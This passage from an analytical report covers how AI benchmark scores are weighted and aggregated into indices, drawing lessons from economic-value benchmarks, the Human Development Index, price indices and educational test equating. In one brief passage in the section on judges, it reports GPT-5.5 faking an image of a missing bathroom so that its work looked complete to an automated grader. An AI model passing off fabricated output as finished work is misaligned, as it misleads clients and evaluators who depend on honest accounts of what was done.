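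When weights could fall almost to zero, the search reversed 54% of pairs on that leaderboard, compared with 11% on GLUE and 12% on SuperGLUE. The difference reflects how much the tests disagree. On a scale where 0 means all tests rank the models identically and 1 means their rankings look random, the leaderboard scored 0.82, GLUE 0.16 and SuperGLUE 0.13. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a diverse collection of tests is necessarily less stable. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96, although their trend line includes two artificial collections, one with identical tests and one with random scores. They found a weaker link in eleven collections that rank by win rate, where the irrelevant change was adding weaker models. In more than half of these collections, this could move a top model at least half the possible distance in the ranking.

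These searches are designed to find the worst case, and ordinary changes to the aggregation rule have milder effects. Colombo and colleagues compared the raw mean with Borda on 105 systems in GLUE, 24 in SuperGLUE and 15 in XTREME, a multilingual collection. On each benchmark, the same system ranked first under both rules. The correlations between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement, were 0.92, 0.91 and 0.82 respectively. But the third-best system on XTREME by mean score ranked sixth by Borda. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) likewise found that Borda gave similar results to the arithmetic and geometric means among the top four systems on GLUE and the top six on SuperGLUE.

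Colombo and colleagues argue for using ranks because they are more robust. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, they replaced the scores on some tasks with scores in reverse order. Corrupting between two and five tasks, depending on the setting, was enough to ruin the ranking by mean score, while their most robust version of Borda held up until ten or eleven tasks were corrupted. The simulation was somewhat biased against the mean, because the corrupted scores could be more widely spread than the uncorrupted ones. On real data, the Borda ranking also changed less than the ranking by mean score when they removed tasks.

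Close results need caution under any averaging rule. If P's and Q's tests have 100 questions each, one more correct answer from P would erase Q's lead in the raw mean. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined public results for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that neighboring ranks often do not support the claim that the higher-ranked agent is better.

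Developers can also manipulate an average by training a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in training to put a given model in first place, assuming that such training makes the model the best on those tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, the corresponding numbers were 16 and 44.5. Under the arithmetic mean, a large gain on one test can make up for small deficits on many others. The win rate limits what any one test can contribute, so it is harder to manipulate in this way, even though V and W could upset its ranking.

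## Should benchmarks be weighted by economic value?

An index builder who wants to track AI's effect on the economy has a good reason to count tasks by what they are worth. An equal-weight average gives a puzzle that nobody pays for the same influence as bookkeeping. Wages offer a rough measure of worth. If wᵢ is task i's share of the total wage bill and pᵢ is a model's success rate on it, the value-weighted index is

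V = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Suppose three tasks make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the wage bill, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 40% and 20% of the time. Its value-weighted score is V = 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.61, compared with an unweighted average of 0.50. The weighted score is higher because the model does best on the task employers spend most on.

This sum assumes that success on one task is worth the same whether or not the others go well. Often it isn't. A financial model built on the wrong data is worth little, however good the spreadsheet. Economists call such tasks complements, and a weighted version of the geometric mean suits them better:

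G = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ.

In the example, G is 0.52. Which improvement matters most also depends on the formula. Raising the first task's success rate from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.05 to V and 0.03 to G. Raising the third from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.02 to V but 0.04 to G, because in G, poor performance on the weakest task reduces what the other tasks contribute.

Several benchmarks are presented as measures of economically valuable work. Most use value only to select tasks. The Remote Labor Index also publishes value-weighted figures, but its headline score is not weighted by value.

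### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product (GDP), covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a client. On 220 of these tasks, other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one.

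The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score when the benchmark launched, 47.6%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Every task counts equally, and each occupation supplies five of the 220 tasks regardless of its wage bill, so neither figure is a share of wages.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a dollar value for each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. Weighting by these values would probably have lowered the scores at launch, since models won less often on longer tasks. It would also have made the scores depend heavily on a few tasks. The median task in the full set is worth $147, but the most valuable is worth $32,029, about 6% of the total value of all 1,320 tasks.

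### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 real freelance projects, collected mostly through the platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025). Each project includes its price and the professional's finished work. The projects cover fields such as animation, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

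The automation rate counts a $50 project and a $5,000 project equally. A second measure, dollars earned, adds up the prices of the projects that an AI agent completes. Dividing it by the total price of all the projects, $143,991, gives a value-weighted score:

| Agent | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
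| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

All four agents score lower when projects are weighted by value, because the projects they completed were cheaper than average. The weighting also moves GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4. But each agent completed only four to six projects, so one more success could change the order.

A third measure, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation, tracks how much cheaper the set of projects becomes when clients can choose AI, much as a price index tracks a basket of goods. Suppose the set has two projects, priced at $200 and $800, and AI can do the first for $10 but fails at the second. The automation rate is 50% and the share of value earned is 20%. The cheapest way to complete both projects costs $810 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 19%.

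By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best automation rate to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%. Some of the increase may come from improvements to the agents' setup, which now includes up to 24 hours per project, more professional software and a second agent that criticizes their drafts. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, ranks models by automation rate alone, so it does not show whether newer models also complete more expensive projects than older ones did.

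### APEX and other measures of professional work

Mercor, a company that offers evaluations and training data to AI developers, bases its benchmarks on a few highly paid professions. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 cases, 100 each for investment banking associates, management consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors. GPT-5 scored highest, with 67.0%. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 480 tasks that leaves out doctors and requires agents to navigate files and applications. The best score was initially 24.0%. Mercor has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, but it revised the benchmark in September 2026, so the two scores may not be comparable.

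APEX takes its tasks from valuable professions, and its creators don't claim that these tasks represent the wider economy. The tasks may not represent those professions either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the creators of APEX-Agents used language models to make tasks harder, with an unclear effect on how typical they are.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers more fields, with 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate on its leaderboard, at 45.9%. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) catalogs more than 13,000 AI tools already in use and estimates how far they could affect the work of 151 million people. It measures the workforce's exposure to AI products, so it can't rank models by capability.

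### What a success rate is worth

Even with perfect weights, multiplying a wage share by a success rate can overstate the benefit of AI. Someone has to check the work, and redo it if it is bad. Patwardhan and colleagues model this for GDPval. If an expert tries the model once and does the task by hand when the result is unsatisfactory, the expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − p)H,

where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its output, H the time to do the task by hand and p the chance that the output is good enough. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 took under five minutes and had a success rate of 39%, so T is about 360 minutes. The expert saves roughly 11% of the time, although the formula for V would credit GPT-5 with 39% of the task's value.

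Below a success rate of about 28%, trying the model wastes time. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the expert slower than working alone. In the three-task example, the third task adds 0.04 to V, but with the same review time, a success rate of 0.2 would have negative value. The calculation somewhat understates AI's value because it leaves out the time spent reviewing a human's work. But it also leaves out the harm from disastrous errors. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its outputs as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

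### Prices change as AI improves

AI may lower the price of the work it takes over, and this can cause an index weighted by current wages to fall. Suppose the first task in the example becomes 80% cheaper while the amount of work stays the same. The three shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 17%, 50% and 33%. With the new weights, V falls from 0.61 to 0.42, although the model is as good as before.

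The usual remedy is to keep the weights from a base year. The index then measures how much of that year's work AI could do, and it rises only when success rates rise. RLI's fixed set of projects works this way. But fixed weights gradually go out of date as people move into work that did not exist in the base year. Clark weighs the growth of AI's abilities against the growth of human comparative advantage, the work that people remain relatively better placed to do. Mazeika and colleagues reply that AI differs from calculating machines, which could not do the jobs that human calculators moved into. They expect that an AI able to do all current remote work, without narrow training for the test, would probably have skills general enough for new jobs too. This is plausible for an AI that scores near 100%, but much less so for one that scores 16%.

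### Tasks are not jobs

Employers pay for whole jobs, and much of a job is finding out what needs doing. Benchmark instructions usually specify this already. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents to mean that professionals delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI can replace the professionals.

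The gap between performance on tasks and performance on jobs is wider when tasks are complementary, meaning that a job depends on all of them succeeding. If a job required all three tasks in the example, and failures were independent, the model would complete it only about 7% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2). Consistency matters for the same reason. Mercor (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model on the revised APEX-Agents, succeeded in all four attempts on only 56.3% of tasks.

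In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval, where tasks take people about seven hours, and 4% on RLI, where whole projects take 29 hours on average. The type of work probably explains more of this gap than its length does. RLI has far more visual and audio work, at which models are weaker, and the Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI did not fall as projects got longer.

### Who judges the work

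Most valuable work has no answer key, so these scores depend on someone's judgment. Human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on GDPval and 94.4% of the time on RLI. The RLI figure is weak evidence of reliable judgment because nearly every project fails. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues, who created RLI, expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex.

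Automated judges are cheaper than human ones, but their estimates of success rates can be badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety built one for RLI and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was missing from its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software.

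The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. That may be enough for a leaderboard, but not for a value-weighted index, because its score is supposed to represent a share of wages. APEX-Agents avoids some of this problem by having an AI judge check answers against a list of specific facts, but that works only for tasks where such facts determine whether an answer is correct.

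### Which weights answer which question

Some of the abilities that matter most for safety would get little or no weight in an index based on wages. No employer pays people to evade an AI developer's monitoring, so that ability would get none. AI research commands high salaries but employs so few people that fully automating it would barely raise the total. An index builder could raise the weights of such abilities by hand, but the result would no longer be a share of wages, so a separate index for them is clearer.

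| Weights | Question |
|---|---|
| Wage shares from a fixed year | How much of that year's paid work could AI do? |
| Current wage shares | How much of the work employers pay for now could AI do? |
| Equal weights on a sample of paid work | How often does AI succeed at a task from this sample? |
| Shares of observed AI use | How well does AI do what people already use it for? |
| Severity of possible harm | How close is AI to abilities that could do serious damage? |

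The first two rows require tasks that represent the whole economy, and no current benchmark has them. GDPval and RLI both leave out physical work and work that depends on talking to other people. Weights based on AI use have a different weakness, because usage is what Patwardhan and colleagues call a lagging indicator. Businesses can take years or decades to adopt a new technology.

The choice of weights can change whether a new model counts as progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its general index, which combines many kinds of test. But on the company's own version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower, so it should win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol.

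## What have composite indices outside AI taught?

Statisticians were debating how to weight and average the components of an index long before anyone ranked AI models. They have built composite indices of national development, university quality and consumer prices, and critics have explained in detail what went wrong with several of them.

### The OECD's ten steps

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) for builders of indices that rank countries. The handbook divides the work into ten steps.

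The first step in building a composite index is to define what it should measure and what its parts are. Ideally, builders start from what they want to measure rather than from the available data. The definition then determines which variables belong. An index of how well countries innovate should count new products, which are results, but not research spending, which is an input. Likewise, an index of AI capability should leave out the computing power used to train a model.

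The second step is to select variables and check their quality. The third is to fill in missing values and estimate how reliable each filled-in value is. The fourth is to look for groups of variables that move together and compare these groups with the parts in the definition. The fifth is to normalize the variables, with a choice of nine methods, and the sixth is to choose weights and a formula for combining the scores.

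Statistics alone cannot determine the weights in a composite index. In an index of how ready countries are for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. A builder could reduce both weights to avoid counting one thing twice, or keep them because the two variables describe different activities. The OECD handbook leaves this choice to the builder's judgment of what the index is meant to measure. The builder of an AI index faces the same choice when two coding benchmarks give similar results.

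The seventh step tests how much the results depend on these choices. Uncertainty analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable variables, weights and formulas, and gives each country a range of ranks instead of a single one. Sensitivity analysis then finds which choice causes most of the range. If a country ranks anywhere from 3rd to 12th, but only from 3rd to 5th once the normalization method is fixed, the choice of normalization method most needs justifying. The handbook notes that very few studies mention this kind of uncertainty.

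The last three steps are to break the index down into its parts, compare it with other measures and present the results. Breaking it down matters because countries with similar totals can have very different profiles. On the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index that the handbook uses as its main example, Finland scores 74 and Japan 70. But Finland scores 19 on patents to Japan's 100, and 86 on the spread of the internet to Japan's 21.

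An AI index builder who followed these steps would define "capability" in writing before collecting benchmarks, and would publish a range for each model. The third step, which is supposed to produce a complete table, is much harder to follow, because with a score matrix as sparse as Epoch AI's, the builder would have to estimate most of the data.

### Weights are not importance

Parts of an index that move together can have more influence than their weights suggest, as with the overlapping coding benchmarks earlier. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, each weighted one third. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are uncorrelated with either. The squared correlation with the final rating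 is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others, so by this measure teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

To measure a variable's actual influence, Paruolo and colleagues use what they call its main effect:

S = Var(E[I | s])/Var(I).

Here I is the index, s is the score on one variable, and E[I | s] is the average index value among countries with that score. The main effect is the share of the variance in the index that would disappear, on average, if every country had the same score on that variable. If the relationship between the variable and the index is linear, the main effect equals their squared correlation. Unlike the effective weights described earlier, main effects can capture curved relationships and are never negative. They can add up to more than 1 because the influence that correlated variables share is counted for each of them.

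Among the six indices they tested was the 2009 Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme uses to compare countries. For the 142 countries with complete data, the results were:

| Component | Weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| School enrolment | 11% | 0.81 |
| GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 |

Enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same main effect. The correlations between the four components ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, so each component ranked the countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues write that in such a case the weights are "little more than cosmetic".

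The Sustainable Society Index had the opposite problem. Two of its five parts, "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", each had a weight of two sevenths, but the main effect of the first was above 0.6 and that of the second was below 0.1, because some parts of the index were negatively correlated. Builders often cannot fix such a mismatch by adjusting the weights. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each part its declared importance. In four of the five, some of those weights were negative.

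A variable can have a large main effect without driving the index. Even a variable with zero weight can have one if it is closely correlated with weighted variables. The measure is most useful for finding variables that have almost no influence despite a large official weight.

AI index builders should therefore publish each benchmark's measured influence next to its weight. This influence is worth calculating separately for the newest models, because nearly all benchmark scores rise together over several years, which makes every benchmark look influential. The HDI figures also come from countries with no missing data, but when many scores are missing, a benchmark's influence depends partly on which models were tested on it.

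### What a high score can make up for

Until 2010 the Human Development Index (HDI) was the arithmetic mean of its components, so a country could make up for poor health with high income at a constant rate. The United Nations then switched to the geometric mean. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) reports that both versions give equal weight to life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For two components at 0.9 and 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.67. As with benchmark scores, the geometric mean rises more when the weaker component improves than when the stronger one improves by the same amount.

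Martin Ravallion, then a research director at the World Bank, objected to the value the new formula implicitly placed on life. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculated how much extra income would offset a one-year fall in life expectancy in the HDI. It was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by $0.52 and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's HDI. The implied value of a year of life was more than 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while their incomes differed by a factor of 460. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered this value in all but eight of 169 countries.

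These figures follow from the formula. The HDI uses the logarithm of income, so for small changes the trade-off is

y × ln(y/y₀)/(e − e₀),

where y is income per person, e is life expectancy, and y₀ and e₀ are the floors at which each component equals zero. In 2010 the floors were $163 and 20 years. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47 years, which gives about $0.50. The result is tiny because Zimbabwe's income was so close to the floor that ln(y/y₀) was almost zero.

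Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the office that produces the HDI, rejected this reading in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning their ability to lead the lives they choose, and does not put a price on life. Extra income adds very little to capabilities in a rich country, so a year of life there looks enormously valuable by comparison. In a longer version of the reply, he defended the geometric mean with the example of a country struck by an HIV epidemic. Such a country should care more about health than it did before, but the arithmetic mean gave health the same weight regardless.

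Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that the old formula was flawed but replied that a trade-off is the ratio of two weights, so anyone who cares how far one component can substitute for another must also care about the trade-offs. He preferred another formula, based on work by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also limits substitution. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, argued that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs but the HDI produces more sensible rankings.

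Rodríguez's argument explains why the value of a year rises with income, but not why it should be as low as $0.51. That figure depends heavily on the income floor that the index's builder chose. With a floor of $100, which the United Nations adopted a year later, the same formula gives about $3.70 for Zimbabwe. The HDI still uses the geometric mean.

A builder who takes a geometric mean of benchmark scores should likewise calculate the trade-offs, especially near zero. If a model has chance-corrected scores of 0.02 and 0.50, a small gain on the weaker benchmark raises the index 25 times as much as the same gain on the stronger one. People noticed the HDI's $0.51 because they have strong views about what a year of life is worth. Nobody has such views about a point on a benchmark, so an AI index could have equally strange trade-offs without anyone objecting.

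### Long series with changing contents

The OECD handbook lists data over time among the subjects that need more attention in later editions. AI index builders can instead look to price statisticians for advice on continuing a series while its contents change.

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. The basket goes out of date as people's habits change, so statisticians replace it and link the old series to the new one. Suppose the old basket costs $100 in January 2024 and $110 in January 2025. The new basket costs $250 in January 2025 and $260 in January 2026. Prices rose by 10% in the first year and 4% in the second, so the linked index goes from 100 to 110 and then to 114.4. The calculation ignores the jump from $110 to $250. The method needs only one month in which statisticians have priced both baskets, much as linking two benchmarks requires models tested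 on both.

Frequent linking can cause an error called chain drift. Suppose a shop sells only coffee and tea and puts coffee on sale for one week:

| Week | Coffee price | Tea price | Coffee sold | Tea sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $4 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | $2 | $4 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | $4 | $4 | 10 | 10 |

Prices in week 3 are the same as in week 1, so the index should return to 100. A statistician who updates the basket every week first compares the cost of week 1's purchases, which falls from $80 to $60, a ratio of 0.75. The next comparison uses week 2's purchases, whose cost rises from $80 to $140, a ratio of 1.75. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.31, so the index stands at 131. It is too high because shoppers bought so much coffee during the sale that the coffee price had a much larger weight when it rose than when it fell. After ten such sales, the index would be about 15 times its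 correct level.

Linking once a year instead of every week reduces the problem. Another remedy is to calculate each link twice, once with each week's purchases, and take the geometric mean, which brings this example back to exactly 100. The index can still drift in more complicated cases, such as when shoppers stock up during a sale and buy less afterwards. Some statistical offices therefore use multilateral methods, which compare every period in a window with every other, so that the measured change between two periods does not depend on which periods link them.

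Linking each benchmark only to the next one also risks accumulating errors, a concern educational testers share about chained equating. The remedy is to run some old models directly on the newest benchmarks they can still attempt, and check whether the direct comparison agrees with the chain. AI researchers have an advantage here because they can often run an old model again, whereas price statisticians can't go back and collect new prices from a past year. But benchmark scores have no common unit, while prices are all in money. Chain drift in price indices also has a different cause, which is that shoppers respond to prices. A chain of benchmarks goes wrong when the models shared between benchmarks are few or unusual, or when the assumed link function is wrong.

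### New goods and better goods

A new product has no price in the earlier period, so statisticians usually wait until it has been on sale for two periods and include its price changes from then on. Its arrival doesn't change the index, which therefore leaves out whatever people gained from being able to buy it at all. The delay can also be long. The United States added mobile phones to its consumer price index in 1998, about 15 years after the first commercial service there, and so missed most of the early fall in their price. Economists can estimate the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product and treat its arrival as a fall from that price, but the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about demand.

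Quality change is a problem for a price index when a better version of a product replaces an old one. Suppose a shop replaces an $800 laptop with a $900 laptop that has more memory. If both are on sale in the same month, a statistician can treat the $100 difference as the value of the extra quality. If they are not, the statistician can use a hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature. If the estimate for the extra memory is $150, the old laptop would have cost $950 with that memory. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by about 5%, although the new laptop costs more.

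Adjustments for new products and quality change can matter as much as the choice of weights. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists that advised the US Senate, estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. The commission attributed 0.6 points of this to new products and quality change.

In an AI index, a revised benchmark, such as the new version of APEX-Agents, is the closest equivalent of a better laptop. A builder should treat the revision as a separate benchmark and run several models on both versions, rather than continue the old column under the same name. A benchmark for a new ability, such as operating a computer, resembles a new good. Linking it in smoothly keeps the series continuous but may hide that models can now do something they previously couldn't. The comparison is limited because buyers' choices show what extra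 memory is worth to them, whereas harder test questions have no market price.

### Pressure from those being ranked

An index with a sound formula can still be wrong if people alter its data. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked 190 economies on how easily a local company could start up, get permits, pay taxes and so on. In 2020 the Bank suspended the index after staff reported irregularities in the data. Its review found that the irregularities had raised China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition and lowered Azerbaijan from 28th to 34th in the 2020 edition.

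The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reported in September 2021 that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking support from its member countries, including China, for more capital. Staff had considered changing the method, such as by using only the best-performing Chinese city, before they altered the data for three of the indicators. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the 2018 edition, rejected the findings about her role. The Bank discontinued the index in the same month as the firm's report.

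Governments could also improve their rank without altering the data. India's government publicly aimed for the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The data for India covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities were enough to raise the whole country's rank. AI developers do something similar when they train models on material that closely resembles a benchmark.

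An AI index builder can guard against such pressure by fixing the rules before seeing new results, logging every later change and running the tests independently of the developers. Outsiders can also check an AI index more easily than they could check Doing Business, which relied on questionnaires filled in by thousands of lawyers, accountants and officials. Anyone with enough money can rerun a public benchmark on a public model. A rerun would expose an altered score, but it would not show that a developer had trained the model for the test, because the model would get the same high score again.

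## How do educational testers link different tests?

Like price statisticians, exam boards have to continue a series while its contents change. They write new questions for each exam so that students can't learn the answers from earlier years, but some versions turn out harder than others. Psychologists proposed the first formulas for adjusting scores in the early 1920s, after the US Army developed several versions of an intelligence test for First World War recruits. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the methods testers use today.

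### Who takes which test

If students average 60 on test X and 50 on test Y, test Y may be harder, or weaker students may have taken it. Testers have three main ways to tell these explanations apart.

In the single-group design, the same people take both tests, so any difference in the averages comes from the tests. This design needs relatively few people and shows how closely the two sets of scores correlate. But people get tired, or learn something from the first test that helps them on the second. A tester can measure these effects by having half the group take the tests in the opposite order.

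In the random-groups design, the tester gives each person either test X or test Y at random. If the groups are large enough, they have about the same average ability. Each person takes only one test, but the tester needs more people to reach the same precision as when everyone takes both.

Often neither design is possible, because different groups take X and Y on different dates. The tester can then give both groups the same set of questions, called an anchor, either as a separate test or as part of X and Y. If Y's group does better on the anchor, the tester knows that group is abler and allows for the difference. The SAT, an American college admissions test, first used an anchor this way in 1941. The anchor should resemble the full tests in content and average difficulty. Under a long-standing rule, it should have at least 20 questions, or 20% of the test.

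### Matching the scores

Once two groups are comparable, the simplest way to convert scores is linear equating. It matches scores that lie the same number of standard deviations from the average:

y = mean_Y + (sd_Y/sd_X)(x − mean_X).

Suppose scores on test X have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and scores on test Y have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 70 on X is one standard deviation above the mean, so it matches 50 + 15 = 65 on Y. The same formula converts 65 on Y back to 70 on X.

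A prediction doesn't convert back in this way. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear prediction for a student with 70 on X is 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62 on Y, because part of the high score was probably luck. But the best prediction for a student with 62 on Y is about 66 on X, not 70. Testers therefore use regression to predict a missing score and equating to put scores on a common scale.

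Linear equating works well if the two sets of scores have distributions of the same shape. If they don't, it can give impossible scores. In the example, 85 on X converts to 87.5 on Y, even if the maximum on Y is 80. Equipercentile equating avoids this by matching percentile ranks. If 84% of the group scores 70 or less on X, and 84% scores 67 or less on Y, then 70 on X matches 67 on Y. This method needs many test-takers because it estimates the whole distribution, and testers usually smooth out the random bumps.

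With an anchor, a tester can convert scores on X to the anchor and then to Y, which is called chained equating. Suppose the anchor has a standard deviation of 5 in both groups, but the group that took X averages 20 on it and the group that took Y averages 24. A score of 70 on X matches 25 on the anchor, which matches 53 on Y. Without the anchor, the tester would have matched 70 on X with 65 on Y and given the students who took X an extra 12 points.

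Poststratification, the alternative to chaining, estimates how each group would have done on the test it didn't take. It assumes that students with the same anchor score would do equally well on X regardless of group. According to Moses, poststratification has less total error when the groups are similar, while chaining is less biased when they differ a lot. Old and new AI models differ a lot, which suggests that chaining would be less biased for linking AI benchmarks.

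### Errors over many links

When a testing program links each new version of a test to the previous one, errors build up over time. If each link has an independent random error of 2 points, the typical error after nine links is 2 × √9 = 6 points, but it reaches 18 points if every link is off by 2 points in the same direction. Researchers found such drift in both the verbal and mathematics scales of the SAT between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's testers linked each new version to four old ones, which made a single bad link easier to spot and less harmful.

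Vertical scaling, which puts tests for different school grades on one scale, also relies on chains. A third-grader and an eighth-grader can't usefully take the same mathematics test, so testers link grade 3 to grade 4, grade 4 to grade 5, and so on, by giving students in neighboring grades some of the same questions. Moses explains that the growth on such a scale depends on what the shared questions cover. If schools teach division in grades 3 and 4, students in those grades will seem to improve quickly on division and older students slowly. A tester can instead give every grade an additional test covering the whole subject, but this measures growth across the whole subject rather than in what each grade studies.

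The statistical method matters too. On many vertical scales of the 1980s, especially those built with item response theory (a family of latent-variable models for test questions), scores bunched together in higher grades, as if weaker students were catching up. This did not happen on scales built by other methods. Nobody definitively established the cause, although the problem mostly disappeared after testers updated their methods. An AI index that runs from 2023 to 2026 resembles a vertical scale, because no single benchmark is useful for testing the models at both ends.

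### When scores are interchangeable

Anyone can calculate a conversion between two tests, even between a reading test and a mathematics test. Testers reserve the word "equating" for conversions that let them use either score in place of the other, and they ask for five conditions:

- Same construct: both tests measure the same ability.
- Equal reliability: luck affects both scores to the same degree.
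- Symmetry: converting from X to Y and back returns the original score.
- Equity: a test-taker of any ability has no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- Population invariance: every group of test-takers gives the same conversion.

The equity condition requires two tests to be equally reliable, because otherwise a weak student should pick the less reliable one, which offers a better chance of a high score by luck. Moses adds that reliability should also be high, and that both tests should have the same instructions, timing and scoring. No real pair of tests meets all these conditions perfectly, so they serve as goals.

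Population invariance is the easiest condition to check with data. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of how badly a conversion fails it. One of them, for a given score on X, is

RMSD = √(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + …)/sd_Y,

where d is the difference between a subgroup's conversion and the conversion for everyone, and w is the subgroup's share of the test-takers. If 70 on X converts to 65 overall, but to 63 for one half of the group and 67 for the other, the result is 2/15, or 0.13 standard deviations. (The other measure averages such differences over all scores.)

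Conversions between the SAT and its competitor, the ACT, do not meet this condition. The right conversion differs between men and women, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total but only a quarter of the ACT total.

Links that fall short of equating can still be useful. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes four kinds, based on work by the testing experts Robert Mislevy and Robert Linn:

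| Kind of link | What it connects | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Versions of one test, built to the same plan | Using either score in place of the other |
| Calibration | Tests of the same subject that differ in length or difficulty | Comparison on one scale, with unequal precision |
| Projection | Any two tests that one group has taken | A best guess at one score from the other |
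| Moderation | Different tests taken by different groups | Very general comparisons |

Holland and Dorans later sorted links by what the tests have in common. In their scheme, a concordance connects tests with similar content and uses, like the SAT and ACT. Battery scaling rescales scores on tests of different abilities so that they have the same average and spread in one group of people, as z-scores do for AI benchmarks. A model with a z-score of 1 in both coding and mathematics is equally far above the average of the tested models in both, measured in standard deviations, but that doesn't mean it is equally good at both.

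Dorans argued that testers should publish a concordance only if the two tests have a correlation of at least 0.866. Using one test to predict the other reduces the uncertainty by 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, which is 50% when r is 0.866. When Virginia replaced one commercial test with another in 1997, a sample of 596 students took both. Their eighth-grade mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.81, which reduces the uncertainty by only 41%.

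### The reading scores of 1986

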